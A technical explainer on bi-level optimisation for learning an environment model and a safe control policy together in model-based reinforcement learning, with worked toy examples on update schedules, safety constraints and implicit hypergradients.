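# Bi-level optimisation for learning an environment model and a safe control policy together

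## The problem: safe control in an environment that must be learned

A robot or vehicle often has to avoid dangerous conditions even though nobody can write down exactly how it will respond to a command. Its controller must learn both how the environment behaves and how to act in it, and each depends on the other. To address this problem, researchers have combined reinforcement learning, in which a controller acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour, with bi-level optimisation, which deals with optimisation problems nested inside other optimisation problems.

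### Policies and learned models

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. A policy π is the rule that chooses an action in each state; in current practice it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. Its return is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

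J(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ·r(s_1, a_1) + γ²·r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

Here E is the average over the randomness of the environment and the policy, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the effective planning horizon is about 100 steps.

Someone who knows P can compute a good policy directly. In model-based reinforcement learning, P is unknown, so the controller learns a substitute, an environment model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The controller runs its current policy in the real environment and records what happens, adjusts the model until its predictions match the record, improves the policy on trajectories that the model simulates, and then repeats the process with the improved policy. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran,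 Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes an implementation in which the model is a set of four neural networks. Each network predicts how the state will change over one time step and is trained to minimise the squared error of that prediction. Simulated trajectories are easy to generate, so the method needs little real data.

Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that building an accurate model of everything before planning would take data from every part of the state space, including parts the policy should avoid. A car that is meant to stay on the road does not need precise predictions of the different ways it might tumble and crash, and collecting the data for them would be dangerous. The loop therefore builds the model gradually, around the states that the task involves.

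This saves data, but it makes the two learners depend on each other. The policy determines which states the controller visits, and so where the model has data, while the model determines which policies look good and which look safe. Suppose a warehouse robot has only ever driven slowly. Its model fits slow driving well and extrapolates to fast driving, perhaps predicting that the brakes will work just as they did before. A policy optimised in this model will speed up, since the simulation has no penalty for speed, and the robot will then drive on the real floor at speeds for which the model has no data.

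If a thousand candidate policies all have slightly wrong predicted costs, the one with the lowest predicted cost is probably one whose cost the model underestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned models fail, describes this tendency of optimisation to favour actions with over-optimistic predictions and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Accurate prediction near a dangerous region also requires data from near that region, which a well-behaved policy does not supply.

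### How far a small model error carries

How accurate must the model be before a low predicted cost means anything? The usual answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Let c(s, a) be a cost between 0 and c_max that the controller pays for being in bad states. Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's next-state distribution and the real one. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Then for any fixed policy the predicted and the real discounted cost differ by at most

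γ·e·c_max / (1 − γ)²,

which is about e·c_max/(1 − γ)² when γ is close to 1.

The proof uses the fact that the predicted and real distributions over states differ by at most e after one step, 2e after two steps and t·e after t steps. The expected cost at step t is therefore off by at most t·e·c_max, and the discounted sum of these errors is the bound. Rajeswaran and colleagues give the same proof for rewards that may be positive or negative, which doubles the constant.

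If the model is within one percentage point at every step (e = 0.01), with γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The total cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the lemma is almost uninformative even for a model this accurate.

Part of this is slack in the proof. The quantity t·e passes 1 after a hundred steps, although no two distributions can differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, repaired this by tracking how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t is left after t steps, and the gap in cost is at most

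c_max·[ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)) ].

With the same numbers, the bound is about 49.7. This bound is tighter, and it cannot be tightened further, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of two-state processes that reach it exactly. In their example, recast in terms of cost, a machine starts in a safe state that costs nothing. In the real environment, it slips with probability 0.01 per step into a broken state that costs 1 per step forever. In the model, it never slips. The predicted cost is therefore 0, while the real cost is 49.7, about half the worst possible. To bring the guaranteed gap down to about 1, the error per step would have to be about one in ten thousand. For a policy trained in the model, the guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the best policy in the real environment is twice the gap, which here is again nearly the whole range of possible costs.

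These bounds use the model's worst error anywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy meets inside the model. This average is a better measure of the error that matters, but it changes whenever the policy changes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by bounding the error with two terms, one for the model's error on its training data and one for the distance between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected those data. The survey also attributes the practice of simulating only short stretches, often under ten steps, to this compounding of errors. Short simulations help with prediction, but they don't reach a hazard fifty steps ahead.

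Since the worst case is exact, a better analysis of the same quantity will not fix the approach. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from the model's learning objective. That objective should take into account the policy that will use the model, which makes a nested formulation attractive.

### What "safe" can mean

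The most common requirement is a limit on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks for the policy with the highest return J(π) among those whose expected discounted cost J_c(π) stays at or below a limit d. The standard way to solve it introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price per unit of cost, and looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d).

Algorithms alternate between improving the policy for the current penalty weight λ and adjusting λ. For any fixed λ, improving the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty on cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ tends to rise while the policy exceeds the cost limit and fall while it stays within it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets a high final λ as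 a sign that the controller is giving up a lot of reward to keep the cost down. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute the CMDP's popularity to the fact that cost adds up over time just as reward does, so the same methods handle both.

A chance constraint requires the probability of never entering the unsafe region during a run to be at least a stated value 1 − δ. A stricter requirement is that the controller never enter the region.

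For example, a robot might cross a yard in 100 steps and incur an undiscounted cost of 1 for each step it spends in a forbidden zone. The cost limit is 1, and the chance constraint requires a probability of at least 0.95. Under one policy, the robot clips the corner of the zone for one step on every crossing. Under a second, it avoids the zone on 99 crossings in 100, but on the other it enters immediately and is stuck there for all 100 steps. Under a third, it takes a detour around the zone.

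| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of never entering | Cost limit of 1 | Chance constraint of 0.95 | Never enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the corner | 1 | 0 | met | violated | violated |
| Rarely gets stuck | 1 | 0.99 | met | met | violated |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | met | met | met |

The CMDP does not distinguish between the first two, because low cost at other times can offset a visit to the unsafe region. This is the main criticism of the CMDP in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022).

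A tighter limit can guarantee the chance constraint, because the probability of ever entering the zone is at most the expected number of steps spent there. An undiscounted limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees at least a 0.95 probability of staying out. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. In the example, a limit of 0.05 would rule out the second policy, even though it comfortably satisfies the chance constraint. Discounting also weakens the guarantee. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate the loss when the limit is rescaled to match the discounted sum; for a run of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, their formula lowers the guaranteed probability from 0.95 to about 0.91. They still trained their humanoid robot and drone with a smoothed, discounted cost. Using the chance constraint directly tended to stall learning,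 possibly because a signal that only records whether a whole run was safe is so sparse.

In some environments, no policy can guarantee that the system never enters the unsafe region. If the noise is unbounded, like the Gaussian noise that many models assume, every step carries some probability of landing there, and a chance constraint is the strongest requirement that can be met. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only once training has converged from those that also guarantee it during training. This difference may matter more than the choice of constraint formula when the learning loop gathers data by running half-trained policies on a real machine.

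Checking any of these requirements by simulation takes a great many trajectories. A barrier function replaces them with conditions on single steps. In *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020), the function is positive on unsafe states, zero or negative elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory, so a system that starts at or below zero cannot reach the unsafe region. For random dynamics, the function B is never negative, is at least 1 on unsafe states and at most η at the start, and its expected value does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching the unsafe region is then at most η, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with η has a probability of at most η of reaching 1. Many control engineers reverse the sign and use a function h that is zero or positive on safe states. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control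 Barrier Functions* (2023) requires that some action keep h at the next step at or above (1 − a) times its present value, for a constant a between 0 and 1, which lets the system approach the boundary but not cross it. Earlier conditions did not let the system even approach the boundary, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) considers stricter than safety requires. All these conditions depend on the next state, so when a learned model predicts that state, the proof holds for the model but not necessarily for the real environment.

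### Problems with a problem inside

In general notation, a bi-level problem reads

minimise F(x, y) over x, subject to G(x, y) ≤ 0 and y ∈ S(x),

where S(x) is the set of all y that minimise f(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0.

In the upper level, the leader chooses x. In the lower level, the follower sees x and picks a response from S(x), the set of best responses to x. The leader anticipates this response when choosing x. Either the policy or the model can be the leader. Both can also be placed in the upper level, as in Wang and colleagues' work on soft barriers, where the lower level searches for a barrier function.

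The follower sometimes has several best responses. For example, two models may fit the recorded data equally well but make different predictions about a ledge that the robot has never approached. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the two usual conventions. In the optimistic version, the follower picks whichever of these responses is best for the leader, and in the pessimistic version it picks the worst. The pessimistic version seems more cautious, but it is harder to solve because searching for the worst of these responses in effect adds a third level, as *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) points out.

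Some procedures are easily mistaken for bi-level optimisation but can reach very different solutions, as a toy example shows. A vehicle's policy is a single number, its speed x, and its model is another, the predicted skid y. Data collected at speed x always show a skid of exactly x, so the prediction error is f = (y − x)². The controller's loss, F = (x − 1)² + y², penalises speeds far from 1 and large predicted skids.

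| Procedure | Speed | Predicted skid | Real skid | Predicted loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the model once, at speed 0, then plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimise F + f jointly | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Alternate, each side treating the other as fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bi-level, with the policy as leader | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fitting the model once and then planning fails because the model has been fitted only to data from a standing vehicle. Optimising the joint objective gives a lower real loss, but it distorts the model by trading prediction accuracy for a policy that looks better. The resulting model predicts half the skid that appears in the data, which is about the worst kind of error for a controller that has to be safe. The bi-level problem prevents this trade-off by requiring the model to be a best response to the data.

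Alternating between model and policy updates produces the failure that is hardest to notice, because the model ends up accurate even though the vehicle drives twice as fast as it should. Each policy update treats the predicted skid as fixed and ignores that the prediction will rise with the vehicle's speed. Rajeswaran and colleagues make the same distinction between learners that each update against a fixed opponent and a leader that takes the follower's reaction into account. The distinction would disappear if the model had learned the general rule that skid equals speed, but the controller does not have such a globally accurate model.

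*Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) stresses that solving the nested problem exactly requires a global solution at the lower level for every choice at the upper level. This is infeasible when the lower level is a neural network, so in practice the follower takes a number of gradient steps and stops. In the toy case, even with a perfect follower, the speed still settles at 1 unless the leader's derivative (the hypergradient) includes the follower's reaction.

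## Which learner leads: the order of model fitting and policy improvement

A loop that alternates between fitting a model and improving a policy needs a schedule. One learner may train to completion before the other updates, or both may take small steps together. In 2020, Rajeswaran and colleagues put the possible schedules in one framework by describing the loop as a game between a policy player and a model player.

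### The game and four ways to play it

Let J(π, M) be the return of policy π when model M simulates the environment, and J(π), as before, its return in the real environment. The policy player chooses π to maximise J(π, M). The model player chooses M to minimise ℓ(M, π), the average prediction error over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions. For Gaussians with the same fixed variance, it is proportional to the squared error between their means. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice, so the policy is the best one in the model, and the model is the best fit to the data that this policy collects.

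Rajeswaran and colleagues compare four procedures for finding such a pair. Below, π and M are the current policy and model, π′ and M′ are the next ones, and α and β are step sizes.

| Procedure | Policy update | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | π′ = π + α·∇J(π, M) | M′ = M − β·∇ℓ(M, π) |
| Simultaneous best responses | π′ = the policy with the highest J(·, M) | M′ = the model with the lowest ℓ(·, π) |
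| Policy as leader | Second: π′ = π + α·∇J(π, M′) | First: M′ = the model with the lowest ℓ(·, π) |
| Model as leader | First: π′ = the policy with the highest J(·, M) | Second: M′ = M − β·∇ℓ(M, π′) |

Simultaneous gradient steps make poor use of real data, since the policy takes only one small step on each improved model. Simultaneous best responses change the policy and the model too much at once. A large policy change takes the robot to states where the model has no data, and a large model change can make a previously optimal policy perform badly.

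The leader takes small steps, and between them the follower moves to its best response, or close to it. This is called time-scale separation. The order of updates within a round also matters. When the policy leads, it improves in the updated model M′ rather than the outdated M, so the method differs from simultaneous updates even if the model takes only one gradient step per round. If the follower always responds optimally, progress can be measured by the leader's objective, whereas in a general game no single number has to improve as the players approach an equilibrium.

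Rajeswaran and colleagues use the first-order approximation, which leaves the follower's reaction out of the leader's gradient, so the term "leader" slightly overstates that learner's role. The leader differs from the follower only in updating more slowly and, within each round, updating second.

In their code, the two versions are even closer. Both run the same loop with the same networks and policy optimiser, natural policy gradient, which limits how far one step can change the policy's action probabilities. With the policy as leader, each round fits the model with 100 passes over the latest 2,500 samples, then takes 4 policy steps. With the model as leader, each round takes 25 policy steps, then fits the model with 10 passes over all the data so far. The model changes more slowly in this version because the old data is kept, so each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

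The framework also divides older methods into two families, both of which address the problem of a policy drifting away from the data used to fit its model. Trust-region methods fit a local model and keep each new policy close to the last one, so the policy leads. Data-aggregation methods optimise the policy freely and fit the model to all the data collected so far, so the model leads.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

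Theorem 1 in the 2020 paper bounds how much real return the policy at an approximate equilibrium can lose. Suppose that the model's error on the policy's own data is at most e_fit at every time step, that no other policy beats π in the model by more than e_plan, and that rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Then π falls short of the best real policy, π*, by at most

2γ·R_max·√e_fit / (1 − γ)² + e_plan + 2·R_max·D / (1 − γ).

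Here D is the total variation distance between the distributions of states and actions that π* would visit in the real environment and in the model. Both distributions give later steps less weight.

The proof compares the real returns of π* and π in three steps. Evaluating π* in the model instead of the real environment lowers its return by at most the term with D, the transfer term. Replacing π* with π inside the model lowers the return by at most e_plan, the planning term. Evaluating π in the real environment instead of the model lowers its return by at most the term with e_fit, the fitting term. This last bound follows from a version of the simulation lemma that requires the model to be accurate only in the parts of the environment that π visits.

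More computation shrinks the planning term, and more data shrinks the fitting term if the model is flexible enough, but neither necessarily shrinks the transfer term. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal through a long corridor or a short one. It has only ever used the long one, and its model wrongly predicts that a locked door blocks the short one. The model fits the robot's data perfectly and the policy is the best one in the model, so the fitting and planning terms are both zero and further updates change nothing. The best policy in the real building takes the short corridor. Under that policy, the real robot would drive through the corridor while the simulated robot would stop at the door, and D measures the distance between these two outcomes.

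Suppose the model makes the opposite mistake and predicts level floor where the short corridor has a flight of stairs. The policy will send the robot there, and the new data will correct the model, but only after the robot has fallen. The loop therefore corrects over-optimistic predictions by acting on them, and it can leave over-pessimistic ones in place forever. When a controller has to be safe, over-pessimistic errors are much preferable. The theorem only concerns lost return at the equilibrium and does not limit what the robot does before learning reaches that point.

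Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the transfer term to incomplete exploration and note that model-free methods have a similar term. They suggest reducing it by starting runs from a wide range of states, if necessary by first running an exploratory policy for a few steps. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine with an unsafe region it means deliberately starting in states that a careful policy would avoid.

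The theorem's numerical guarantee is about as weak as the simulation lemma's. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible return is 100. The fitting term stays below 1 only if e_fit is less than about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the transfer term reaches 100 once D reaches 0.5.

Only part of this argument is needed for safety, because checking whether a policy respects a cost limit does not require knowing how π* would have performed. The transfer term therefore drops out, and the gap between the predicted and real cost of π is no larger than the fitting term, with the maximum cost c_max in place of R_max. This bound holds only for the policy that collected the data. After an update, the guarantee has to be extended to the new policy, which is easier if the policy has changed only a little.

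### The experiments of 2020

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran all four procedures on simulated robots, using five random seeds for each procedure. A three-fingered claw had to turn a tap to a given angle, a four-legged robot had to turn to face a given direction, a seven-joint arm had to reach points in space, and a 24-joint hand had to reorient a pen. The goals changed at random every episode, so the policy could not memorise one movement.

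Simultaneous gradient steps eventually came close to a 100% success rate, but they learned much more slowly than the versions with a leader, and their performance fluctuated rapidly. Simultaneous best responses made no consistent progress. Both versions with a leader learned all four tasks and improved almost steadily, and the policy-led version was faster. On the claw and the four-legged robot, soft actor-critic, a state-of-the-art model-free method, needed about as much data as the simultaneous gradient steps.

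They also ran the policy-led and model-led versions on standard benchmark tasks, including a pendulum and a hopping leg. The policy-led version needed about half the data of the best earlier model-based method, and nearly a tenth of what the other baselines needed. They took the competitors' curves from earlier publications. The results were strong for 2020 but are weak evidence of how the method would rank today.

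The simulated trajectories in these experiments ran for up to 500 steps, whereas many other methods use about ten. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the way their schedules keep the policy near the model's data, and a test on the claw supports their explanation. They started the real and simulated claws in the same state and compared the predicted angle of the tap with the real one. The error was smaller when the policy chose actions separately in each environment than when the simulation replayed the actions recorded in the real one, which suggests that the policy steers both claws towards states where the model is accurate. The policy-led schedule had the lower prediction error early in training, but the model-led schedule had the lower error by the end.

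Two further tests changed the reaching arm or its task midway through training. When the forearm changed length after 10,000 samples, the policy-led version recovered faster because its small buffer soon dropped the data from the old arm. When the goals moved to a different region after 8,000 samples, the model-led version recovered faster because its model had been trained on a broader range of movements and still applied. Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that the policy should lead where the environment may drift, and the model where the task may change. The advice is sensible, but the two versions also differ in their data buffers, and the explanation for the results rests mostly on that difference. A policy-led version with a large buffer might therefore have behaved quite differently.

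Rajeswaran and colleagues did not test any safety constraint, such as a cost limit. They reported success rates, rewards and distances to the goal, but not the number of dangerous events during training. Steady improvement in the success rate is a good but indirect sign of safety, because large swings in behaviour can take a robot into unfamiliar states.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence on the value of a leader. The study used a fixed set of recorded data. The policy led, and the follower was the model that was worst for the policy among those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. On a simulated two-legged walker, plain alternation earned the lowest return. Restoring the missing part of the leader's gradient helped only marginally, but return rose substantially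 when the policy also accounted for how the constraint on the model would respond. The study also found that the policy should learn more slowly than the model, in line with the policy-led schedule of 2020. This comparison covers one task, and its follower is an adversary that never receives new data, so it does not settle which learner should lead when a robot is still collecting data.

### A toy system in which full alternation never settles

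A system with one policy parameter and one model parameter shows how the update schedule can affect safety. A machine takes an action u ≥ 0, and the real load on one of its joints is g(u) = u + 2u³. A load above 3 is unsafe. The reward rises with u, so the best safe action is u = 1, where the load is 3.

The controller models the unknown load g(u) as a line through the origin, m·u. Each refit matches the line to the load at the current action, which gives m = g(u)/u = 1 + 2u². The policy's best response is the largest action with a predicted load of at most 3, which is u = 3/m.

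Suppose the machine starts at u = 0.5, with a safe load of 0.75. The fitted slope is m = 1.5, so the model permits u = 2, where the real load is 18, six times the limit. Refitting gives m = 9, and the policy lowers u to 0.33. The load there is so light that the next refit permits u = 2.45. The swings widen until u alternates between 0.177 and 2.823. At the higher value, the model predicts a load of 3, but the real load is about 47.8.

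After every refit, the model is exact at the action it was just fitted to, so checking it against the latest data would show no error. But the model and the policy each overcorrect. Near u = 1, an action that is too low by a small amount x makes the next one too high by about 4x/3, so the error changes sign and grows by a third every round. In the strictly simultaneous version, where the model fits the previous policy's data, the machine goes through the same actions but takes each of the later ones twice.

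The remedy is to slow one side down. In the table below, the number in brackets is the real load.

| Round | Full alternation | Policy moves a quarter of the way | Model moves a quarter of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (0.75) | 0.5 (0.75) | 0.5 (0.75) |
| 1 | 2 (18) | 0.875 (2.21) | 2 (18) |
| 2 | 0.333 (0.41) | 0.953 (2.68) | 0.889 (2.29) |
| 3 | 2.45 (32.0) | 0.981 (2.87) | 0.944 (2.63) |
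| 4 | 0.230 (0.25) | 0.992 (2.95) | 0.975 (2.83) |

When the policy moves only a quarter of the way towards the action the model allows, it approaches u = 1 from below and never exceeds the limit. Close to u = 1, each round reduces the remaining distance to 5/12 of its previous value.

Slowing the model down also leads to u = 1, but only after a load of 18 in the first round. The policy, as follower, chooses the largest action allowed by a model fitted only to data from gentle actions. If the model instead keeps all its data and fits the line by least squares, as the model-led version of 2020 roughly does, the single measurement at u = 2 dominates the fit. The next two actions are about 0.35 and 0.36, so the machine is now safe but runs at about a third of what it could do. The high load in the first round is a good reason to let the policy lead when gathering data is itself dangerous.

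A policy can converge and still take unsafe actions along the way. A policy that moves halfway each time converges faster than one that moves a quarter of the way, but its first step from u = 0.5 goes to u = 1.25, where the load is about 5.2 and over the limit. That first step stays within the limit only if the policy moves at most a third of the way. If the machine starts above u = 1, the quarter-step policy also converges, but every action along the way is unsafe.

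*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) gives a more general reason for small policy steps. It bounds the real cost of a new policy by the real cost of the old one, plus the change the model predicts, plus an error term that vanishes as the new policy approaches the old one, however inaccurate the model is.

How small the step must be depends on the environment. If the real response were u + 8u⁵, the load at u = 0.5 would again be exactly 0.75. The controller would fit the same line and take the same quarter step to 0.875, where the load would be about 5. Measurements at the starting point cannot distinguish the two machines, so choosing a step size that is safe for both requires prior knowledge of how steeply the load can rise.

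In the earlier example of the skidding vehicle, alternation settled at the wrong speed. Here the resting point is correct, because a policy that stays there has a predicted load of 3 and the model is exact at that action, but full alternation never reaches it. A leader in the full sense would avoid both failures. It would use the fact that refitting at any action u gives m = 1 + 2u², solve for the largest u with u·(1 + 2u²) ≤ 3, and go straight to u = 1. This requires information about how the data change with the action.

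### Where each scheme puts its variables

*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) pairs the model with an action-value function, which estimates the return that follows each action, instead of a policy. The model leads, but unlike in the model-led game, the upper level adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected return. The lower level trains the action-value function to be consistent with that model.

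Other schemes put both learners at the upper level and check safety at the lower level. In *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) learn the controller together with the unknown parameters of a system of differential equations, while the lower level searches for a certificate. If there is none, a slack variable measures how far the search was from succeeding. Wang and colleagues' work on soft barriers has the same structure, with a probabilistic barrier function at the lower level.

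Order still matters when the policy and model are on the same level. In the soft-barrier formulation, the upper objective adds the return, a safety penalty and the model's fit to the data. Optimising this sum directly would allow the same distortion of the model as joint optimisation in the skid example. The algorithm avoids this by updating the model only to fit the data, several times for each policy step, so in practice the policy leads the model here too.

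In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) use the upper level to learn the safety rule, for example the positions of two walls that a robot must stay between, from runs that a person has labelled safe or unsafe. The lower level trains a policy under that rule, and the scheme has no environment model. Zanger and colleagues have a model and a cost limit but don't state a nested problem, so their method simply alternates between fitting the model and improving the policy.

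| Scheme | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeswaran and colleagues, policy as leader | Policy | Environment model |
| Rajeswaran and colleagues, model as leader | Environment model | Policy |
| *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* | Environment model | Action-value function |
| Chen and colleagues | Policy | Worst-case environment model and the multiplier on its constraint |
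| Wang and colleagues, joint verification | Controller and unknown model parameters | Certificate parameters and slack variable |
| Wang and colleagues, soft barriers | Policy and environment model | Barrier function and bound on the unsafe probability |
| Yifru and Baheri | Parameters of the safety rule | Cost-limited policy and its multiplier |
| Zanger and colleagues | No nested problem | Model ensemble and cost-limited policy alternate |

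## How the effect of one level reaches the other

The skidding vehicle in the earlier example settled at twice the right speed because its policy updates did not account for how the model would change in response. To avoid this, the leader's update must include how the follower's best response changes with the leader's choice. If the follower is a network trained over thousands of gradient steps, its best response has no explicit formula to differentiate. The implicit function theorem can still give the derivative, using only the point where training ended and not the steps before it.

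### The derivative of a best response

Let the leader's choice x consist of p numbers and the follower's choice y of q numbers, with losses F(x, y) and f(x, y), and let y*(x) be the best response. Suppose that f is smooth and that the lower level has no constraints. At the best response, no small change in y reduces f, so the gradient of f with respect to y is zero:

∇_y f(x, y*(x)) = 0.

This stationarity condition holds for every x, so its derivative with respect to x is zero too:

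C + H·D = 0, and therefore D = −H⁻¹·C.

D is the q × p matrix of derivatives dy*/dx that the leader is missing. H, the Hessian, is the q × q matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to y, and it measures how sharply the follower's loss curves around its minimum. C is the q × p matrix of mixed second derivatives, which measures how much a change in x disturbs the follower's gradient. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

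dF/dx = ∂F/∂x + Dᵀ·∂F/∂y = ∂F/∂x − Cᵀ·H⁻¹·∂F/∂y.

The first term is the direct effect of x, and the second, the implicit term, is its effect through the follower. In the skid example, where f = (y − x)² and F = (x − 1)² + y², H is 2 and C is −2, so D is 1. The hypergradient is 2(x − 1) + 2y, which is zero at x = y = 1/2, the correct speed.

The matrices in this formula can be enormous. If the follower has a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries and fills about four terabytes in single precision. Inverting it directly would take around 10¹⁸ operations. The leader can avoid computing H⁻¹ or D by solving the linear system H·v = ∂F/∂y for a single vector v of length q and then computing Cᵀ·v. Iterative solvers use only products of H with trial vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients, because H·v is the gradient of the single number ∇_y f · v. Anand, Sawant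 and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, timed this method against building D explicitly and found it over a hundred times faster for policy networks with more than 20 parameters.

### Four ways to obtain the implicit term or avoid it

The first option is to solve the linear system approximately by stopping the iterative solver early. This works well if H is far from singular, but neural networks usually have more parameters than they need, so many settings give the same predictions. H is then nearly singular along the directions that leave predictions unchanged, and the solution can be huge or arbitrary. A common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H and shrinks the estimated response.

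Unrolling avoids the linear system by differentiating through the follower's training steps. If the follower takes K gradient steps of size η and H stays constant, the estimated response is

D_K = −η·[ I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)^(K−1) ]·C,

which approaches −H⁻¹·C as K grows, provided that H is positive definite and the steps are small enough. With few steps, it understates the response, especially in directions where the follower's loss is flat. Ordinary automatic differentiation also has to keep every intermediate version of the follower in memory.

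A penalty method removes the nesting by minimising a single objective over x and y together. This objective is F plus a weight ρ times either the amount by which f exceeds its minimum or the squared gradient of f. The first kind of penalty needs no second derivatives of f, but with a finite ρ the model is still biased towards values that lower F. In the skid example with ρ = 10, the vehicle drives at 0.524 while its model predicts a skid of 0.476, so the model still errs in the dangerous direction.

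A larger ρ shrinks this error but does not help if many models fit the data equally well. The penalty is then zero for all of them, and the leader can pick the one that gives its own objective the best value, which is the optimistic version of the problem. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2024), in *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning*, warn that choosing among equally good solutions to benefit the leader can cause overfitting. For a policy that has to be safe, it would mean choosing whichever of these models makes the policy look safest.

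The option that takes the least computation is to drop the implicit term. Rajeswaran and colleagues justify this first-order approximation by its success in other nested problems, such as training image generators against a network trained to detect their fakes. Computing the term would be awkward in their policy-led scheme, because C has to capture how the real data would change if the policy changed. A formula that Anand and colleagues derive for simulated trajectories may offer a way to estimate this change. The derivative of an average over trajectories depends on the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, and the unknown transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on the policy. Real runs would therefore be enough, but every earlier step adds noise to the estimate.

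The table below compares these options on the skid example. The unrolled versions use steps of size 0.1 and start each round from the previous model.

| Method | Estimated change in skid per unit of speed | Speed where the leader settles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact implicit term | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear system with damping of 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Unrolling 1 step | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Unrolling 10 steps | 0.89 | 0.53 |
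| Penalty with ρ = 10 | not computed | 0.52 |
| Implicit term dropped | 0 | 1.00 |

Even a crude estimate of the implicit term is clearly better here than omitting it. This is not always true in larger problems, as the walker experiment by Chen and colleagues showed.

### What the missing term does to a safety penalty

The machine with the loaded joint shows how the omission affects safety. Its controller fits a line m·u to the real load g(u) = u + 2u³. The load limit is 3, and the best safe action is u = 1.

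At u = 1, the fitted slope is m = 3, so a policy update that holds the model fixed uses a predicted load increase of 3 per unit of action. But refitting the model as u increases also makes the line steeper. The follower's loss is (m·u − g(u))², for which H = 2u² = 2 and C = 2u·(m − g′(u)) = 2 × (3 − 7) = −8, so dm/du = 4. The total derivative of the predicted load is m + u·dm/du = 3 + 4 = 7, which equals the slope of the real load.

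The number 7 comes from C, which contains g′(u), the slope of the real response. The fitted line does not give this slope, so the controller has to estimate it by trying more than one action. Measurements at u = 0.9 and u = 1 give loads of 2.358 and 3, neither of which exceeds the limit, and the estimated slope is 6.42. This is a little low because the real curve gets steeper as u increases.

Suppose now that the controller maximises the penalised objective

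u − max(0, g(u) − 3)².

Above the limit, the violation is z = g(u) − 3. As u rises, the reward grows at a rate of 1 and the penalty grows at a rate of 2z times the slope of the load. The policy settles where these rates are equal, at z = 1/(2 × slope). With the full gradient, the slope there is about 7.1, so the policy settles at u ≈ 1.010 with a violation of about 0.070. With the truncated gradient, the slope is about 3.1, so the policy settles at u ≈ 1.023 with a violation of about 0.162.

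The penalty has the same formula in both cases, but the truncated gradient includes less than half of its effect, so the violation grows until it makes up for the missing slope. Multiplying the penalty by about 2.3 would bring the violation back to 0.070, but choosing that factor requires knowing the real slope. If the real load instead flattened out at high actions, the fitted line would be steeper than the real curve, and dropping the term would make the controller too cautious.

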